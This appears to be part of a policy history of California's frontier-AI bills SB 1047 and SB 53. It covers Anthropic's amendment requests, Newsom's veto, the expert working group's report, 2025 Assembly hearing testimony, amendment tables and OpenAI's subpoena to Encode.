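In a much more specific letter to Wicks, dated 23 July, Anthropic (2024) took the position "support if amended" and listed the changes it wanted. It wanted each developer of a model costing over $100 million to publish a safety plan and tell the truth about it, but it did not want the state to decide the plan's contents. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

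Its main reason was that nobody yet knew the best way to make frontier models safe. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. No witness at the hearings had spoken from experience running such a policy at a company.

The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Six days later, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the outcome.

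| Anthropic's request, 23 July | Outcome, 15 August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but some of its powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| Before any harm occurs, enforce only the duty to have an honest safety plan, except where catastrophe is imminent | Partly adopted: the Attorney General could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill |
| Consider the quality of the safety plan when deciding liability for a catastrophe | Adopted |
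| Drop the duty of cloud companies to identify large customers | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | Not adopted |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Not adopted |

The amended text also dropped the penalty of perjury, which Anthropic had called unnecessary. CalChamber had complained about criminal liability too. At the July hearing, Wiener had denied that the bill would send developers to prison and defended the perjury clause as a standard provision that punished only deliberate lies.

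Anthropic was probably the strongest single influence on these amendments, since so many of them match its list. But Min and Irwin had also criticized the Frontier Model Division, doubting that the state could find the staff for such work.

Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It still worried about the compulsory audits, because auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", which was open to interpretation. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the Assembly's Speaker on 19 August, but said there were "still substantial problems" with how the bill was constructed.

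### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it regulated models based on their size and cost, an objection CalChamber's coalition had already raised. The June amendments had partly addressed this by letting the state adjust the computing threshold. But only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, so the law would still not have covered a dangerous model that cost less.

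Newsom's second reason was that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The San Diego founder had made a similar point on 18 June. When Assemblymember Josh Hoover asked the opponents for a better approach, the founder said the state should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the underlying science. Newsom's third reason was that regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were actually developing. This resembles Stoica's complaint about hypothetical risks, though the message does not refer to any witness.

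Newsom rejected the opponents' argument that California should leave the matter to Congress. He also did not base the veto on liability for misuse by others, which CalChamber had objected to at all four hearings.

On 2 July, Patterson asked Wiener whether the governor would support the bill. Wiener replied, "I speak for Scott Wiener, not Gavin Newsom," and added that the legislature had not overridden a veto in almost half a century. Newsom vetoed the bill, and the legislature did not override him. Newsom instead turned to a working group of experts, and Wiener introduced SB 53 the following year.

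## Testimony on SB 53 in 2025

Most of the duties in SB 53 trace back to a working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Its three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Governor of California (2025) described their task as helping the state develop "workable guardrails". Wiener later told the Assembly Privacy committee that the group included one of the most vocal opponents of SB 1047. He did not name the person, but Li had criticised the bill in Fortune in August 2024.

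### The working group's report

The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) drew on published research and on case studies of other industries, such as tobacco, where companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer.

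The authors also cited AI companies' documents, including OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. This was a developer's prediction, not a record of harm, but it was harder to dismiss than a warning from a campaign group.

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The table compares the final bill with six of the group's recommendations, as committee staff and CalChamber quoted them.

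| Recommendation | In the final bill? |
|---|---|
| Developers should disclose the risks of their models and what they do about them | Yes, for large developers |
| Developers must report serious incidents, and users may | Yes |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Yes, for employees who work on these risks |
| Make thresholds easy to update or replace | Weakly: a state department gives advice, but only the legislature can change them |
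| Have independent third parties assess the risks | No, though large developers must disclose how far they used third parties |
| Avoid thresholds based on general features of a company | No: the main duties depend on revenue |

Both sides could therefore quote the report. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, matched four of the bill's provisions to the group's advice but acknowledged that the group had not endorsed any bill. CalChamber quoted the group's warning that small companies can also build risky models, and repeated its example, the Chinese company DeepSeek.

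None of the report's authors testified at either Assembly Privacy committee hearing on SB 53, so legislators could not ask them there whether the bill followed their advice.

### An easy spring

In the Senate, SB 53 contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute. CalChamber took no position on it, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) records no votes against the bill in any Senate committee or on the floor, where it passed 37 to 0. Wiener sat on the Judiciary Committee and voted for the bill there.

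He had said early in the year that he was waiting for the working group. The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill 12 to 0 on 1 July, with all three Republicans in favour, as Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025) shows. The duties to publish and report first appeared in the bill a week later. No Senate policy committee took testimony on them, although they became the core of the law.

### The hearing of 16 July

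Wiener arrived promptly on 16 July, so the Assembly Privacy committee began hearing SB 53 before enough members were present to vote. He contrasted SB 53 with SB 1047, which had required safety testing and created liability. "This is a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill," he said, according to CalMatters.

His first witness was Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who had co-founded eight startups, including the one whose product became Google Docs. Newman said he had never seen a technology "less well understood by the people who are building it". He argued that nobody could predict when catastrophic risks would arise, so the state needed the information that the bill's reports and whistleblowers would provide. Newman spoke for himself and belonged to none of the sponsors, which made him more independent of them than any supporter who had given a prepared statement on SB 1047.

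Olle, of Economic Security California Action, spent her time on CalCompute. She said Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips needed for AI, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. She also pointed to a similar public project in New York, which already had more than 200 researchers working on subjects such as climate models and cancer diagnosis. Newman's two minutes were therefore the only prepared testimony in support of the new duties.

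Daylami, again representing CalChamber, opposed the bill unless it was amended. She said that a developer's size was a poor guide to risk, that the definitions were too broad, and that detailed disclosures could help attackers. She wanted penalties only for significant violations, and a chance for companies to correct mistakes before being penalized. Robert Boykin of TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that once a company had trained one very large model, the bill would also apply to its small, low-risk models.

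Three people lined up to oppose the bill, compared with ten at the same committee's hearing on SB 1047. One of the three, from the Chamber of Progress, praised CalCompute but opposed everything else in the bill. Seven lined up to support it, including representatives of the California Labor Federation and the University of California.

### The argument over audits

The committee's amendments that day required large developers, starting in 2030, to have an independent auditor check every year whether they were following their own safety protocols. In their July analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They acknowledged that there were few qualified auditors and chose the late date to give the market time to grow.

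Daylami replied that no one understood the technology better than its developers, and that the requirement would create "a cottage industry for auditing" without improving safety. Newman had just told the committee that even developers did not understand it well. An auditor would have had to judge whether a company had kept its promises, which takes less expertise than building a model.

Daylami's claim about New York was better supported. The staff had cited the RAISE Act, a similar bill that New York's legislature had passed, as a precedent for compulsory audits. She told the committee that the version New York passed did not require audits. When the staff compared the two bills again in September, they left out the claim about audits, which suggests that she was right.

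The staff also had trouble with the revenue threshold. They quoted the working group's view that computing power was an imperfect test of which developers to regulate, and the committee responded by adding a second test, annual revenue above $100 million. But the group had cautioned against such tests because they could cover large companies that were only experimenting with AI and exempt small companies with powerful models. Combining the revenue test with the computing threshold avoided the first problem but not the second.

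### What members asked in July

Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, said the committee had had about a week to digest the new material and that the staff analysis ran to 53 pages, which she thought was a record. She voted for SB 53 but asked Wiener to spend the next two months working with its opponents and to make sure the governor could support it.

Dixon, the committee's Republican vice-chair, worried that Wiener was moving too fast and that some companies were not working with him. Bauer-Kahan then asked Daylami to confirm that CalChamber had not opposed the Senate version. Daylami said it had taken no position and that Wiener's office had been in touch since before he introduced the bill.

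Alexandra Macedo, another Republican, had voted for the bill in the Judiciary Committee because there was so much information to take in. She did not vote this time, but said she looked forward to supporting it on the floor. In September she cast the committee's only vote against it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025). She did not speak at that hearing.

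### What changed by September

Wiener spent the summer negotiating with industry and with Newsom's administration. The California Legislature's floor analysis lists thirteen changes to the bill, and the table gives the most important ones. The last column compares them with what CalChamber and TechNet had asked for in July, in person or in writing.

| Subject | July, as amended in committee | September | Had opponents asked for this? |
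|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Yes |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million | No, they opposed tests based on company size |
| Models covered | Could include a large developer's smaller models | Only those above 10^26 operations | Yes |
| Companies below the revenue threshold | No duties | Basic reports on frontier models, and incident reports | In part |
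| Updating the definitions | By the Attorney General | By the legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | In part, they wanted lighter enforcement |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence | In part, they wanted less public detail |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only | In part |

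CalChamber objected to calling contractors "employees" in the whistleblower protections, but it suggested another term that would have protected both groups. The amendment went further than CalChamber had asked and dropped contractors altogether. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this excluded outside testers and auditors, who may be among the first to find a problem.

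The definition of a critical safety incident also became much narrower. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights. The September version required a report only if the theft caused death or injury, or met another part of the definition. The state may therefore not learn that a model has been stolen until someone has been hurt.

Opponents also lost a provision in the July version that gave companies 30 days to correct the least serious violations before paying a penalty. CalChamber had asked for 60 days, and in September it complained that the bill no longer gave companies any right to correct violations first.

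### The hearing of 11 September

On 11 September, Adam Billen, Encode's vice-president of public policy, compared AI to social media, which he said had grown without regulation. He pointed out that many companies had already promised to test their models and publish information, and said SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to those promises.

Billen also said the latest amendments brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. The new duties for companies below the revenue threshold did so, but the committee's staff pointed out that removing the audits took the bill further from the group's advice on independent checks.

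Olle repeated her case for CalCompute, which the amendments had not changed. She added that it had been the top recommendation in a report on AI by the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body.

The lobbyist Emily Pappas gave one line of testimony, saying she was there "on behalf of Anthropic. Here today in support." This was the first time in the two years that a leading AI developer had spoken for either bill at an Assembly Privacy hearing. In a letter explaining its support, Anthropic said it preferred federal regulation but thought the technology would advance before Washington acted. It contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and warned that without the law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety programmes.

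Anthropic had an interest in this outcome. The bill would require its competitors to follow practices that Anthropic said it already followed, and the bill was close to what Anthropic had asked for in 2024.

Daylami's testimony was even shorter than the rules required. She thanked Wiener for his work, said CalChamber still opposed the bill unless it was amended, and referred members to its letter "in the interest of time". TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association said they agreed with her.

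### Dixon's questions

When Dixon asked what the worst case was, Wiener named nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and attacks on the banking system or the electric grid, according to CalMatters. He also mentioned chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, but admitted that the bill might not cover this. It almost certainly would not, since its definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that do far greater harm.

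She then asked whether people who wanted to do harm would obey the law. Wiener replied that the bill targeted the companies that build the largest models, and that those companies could design their models to make misuse harder. He conceded that someone could always "go rogue". Bauer-Kahan later added that bad actors would not identify themselves, but that employees who saw a danger could now report it.

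These were reasonable answers, but Dixon had also noticed that a criminal group or a small company with under $500 million in revenue would be "under the radar". Such a developer would not need a safety framework even if its model was above the computing threshold, and if the model was below the threshold, the bill would not apply at all. Wiener defended this as a balance between safety and the burden on startups.

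Dixon's last question was why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener replied, "I can't speak for them," and added that they were not there. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft do not appear in the staff's lists of supporters or opponents. Nobody asked the trade association witnesses for an explanation, and none of them offered one. Dixon still voted for the bill.

### The opposition compared with 2024

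Opponents of SB 53 did not raise several of the main objections to SB 1047. They no longer complained about shutdowns, perjury or having to certify a model's safety in advance, because SB 53 had no such provisions. Nobody repeated Stoica's prediction that everyone would soon be using Chinese models. Opponents also did not tell the committee to wait for Congress, though Boykin suggested that incident reports might be better coordinated nationally.

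CalChamber still said that size was a poor measure of risk, and it still wanted the law to state that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified. The main new objection was that publishing safety measures could expose trade secrets or help attackers. CalChamber compared it to a bank putting the locations of its security cameras online. The bill let companies redact such details if they described what they had removed and why.

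SB 53's narrower scope explains much of the change, and the bill's history supports this. CalChamber took no position until the bill placed reporting duties on developers, then opposed it. It still opposed the bill after amendments narrowed it between July and September, although its tone changed. Wiener's early contact with industry probably helped too, since Daylami thanked him for it at the July hearing. The veto had also given both sides a reason to compromise, because Wiener needed Newsom's signature and Newsom had said the state should act.

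### OpenAI's subpoena to Encode

In August 2025, while the bill was in the Assembly, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode in its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin, who had since become Encode's general counsel, made this public on X in October, after Newsom had signed the bill. Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening with a demand for documents, including his private messages with California legislators. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics and denied that Musk had funded Encode's work.

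Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had intervened in the lawsuit on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring, so it was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about Encode's funding. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed a campaigner's messages to legislators to learn about that. Nobody mentioned the subpoena at the September hearing.

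### The law in late 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower disclosures. Neither report will identify the companies involved. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature by the same date on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. A plan for CalCompute is also due then if the state has funded the work.

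On 16 July 2025, Dixon asked Wiener what he had learned from SB 1047. Wiener said that some people in industry wanted good safety rules, while others would oppose "the most minimal thing". He said the bill had become "a symbol and a proxy", and that much of the debate had little to do with its text. He blamed both supporters and opponents for describing a bigger bill than he had written.
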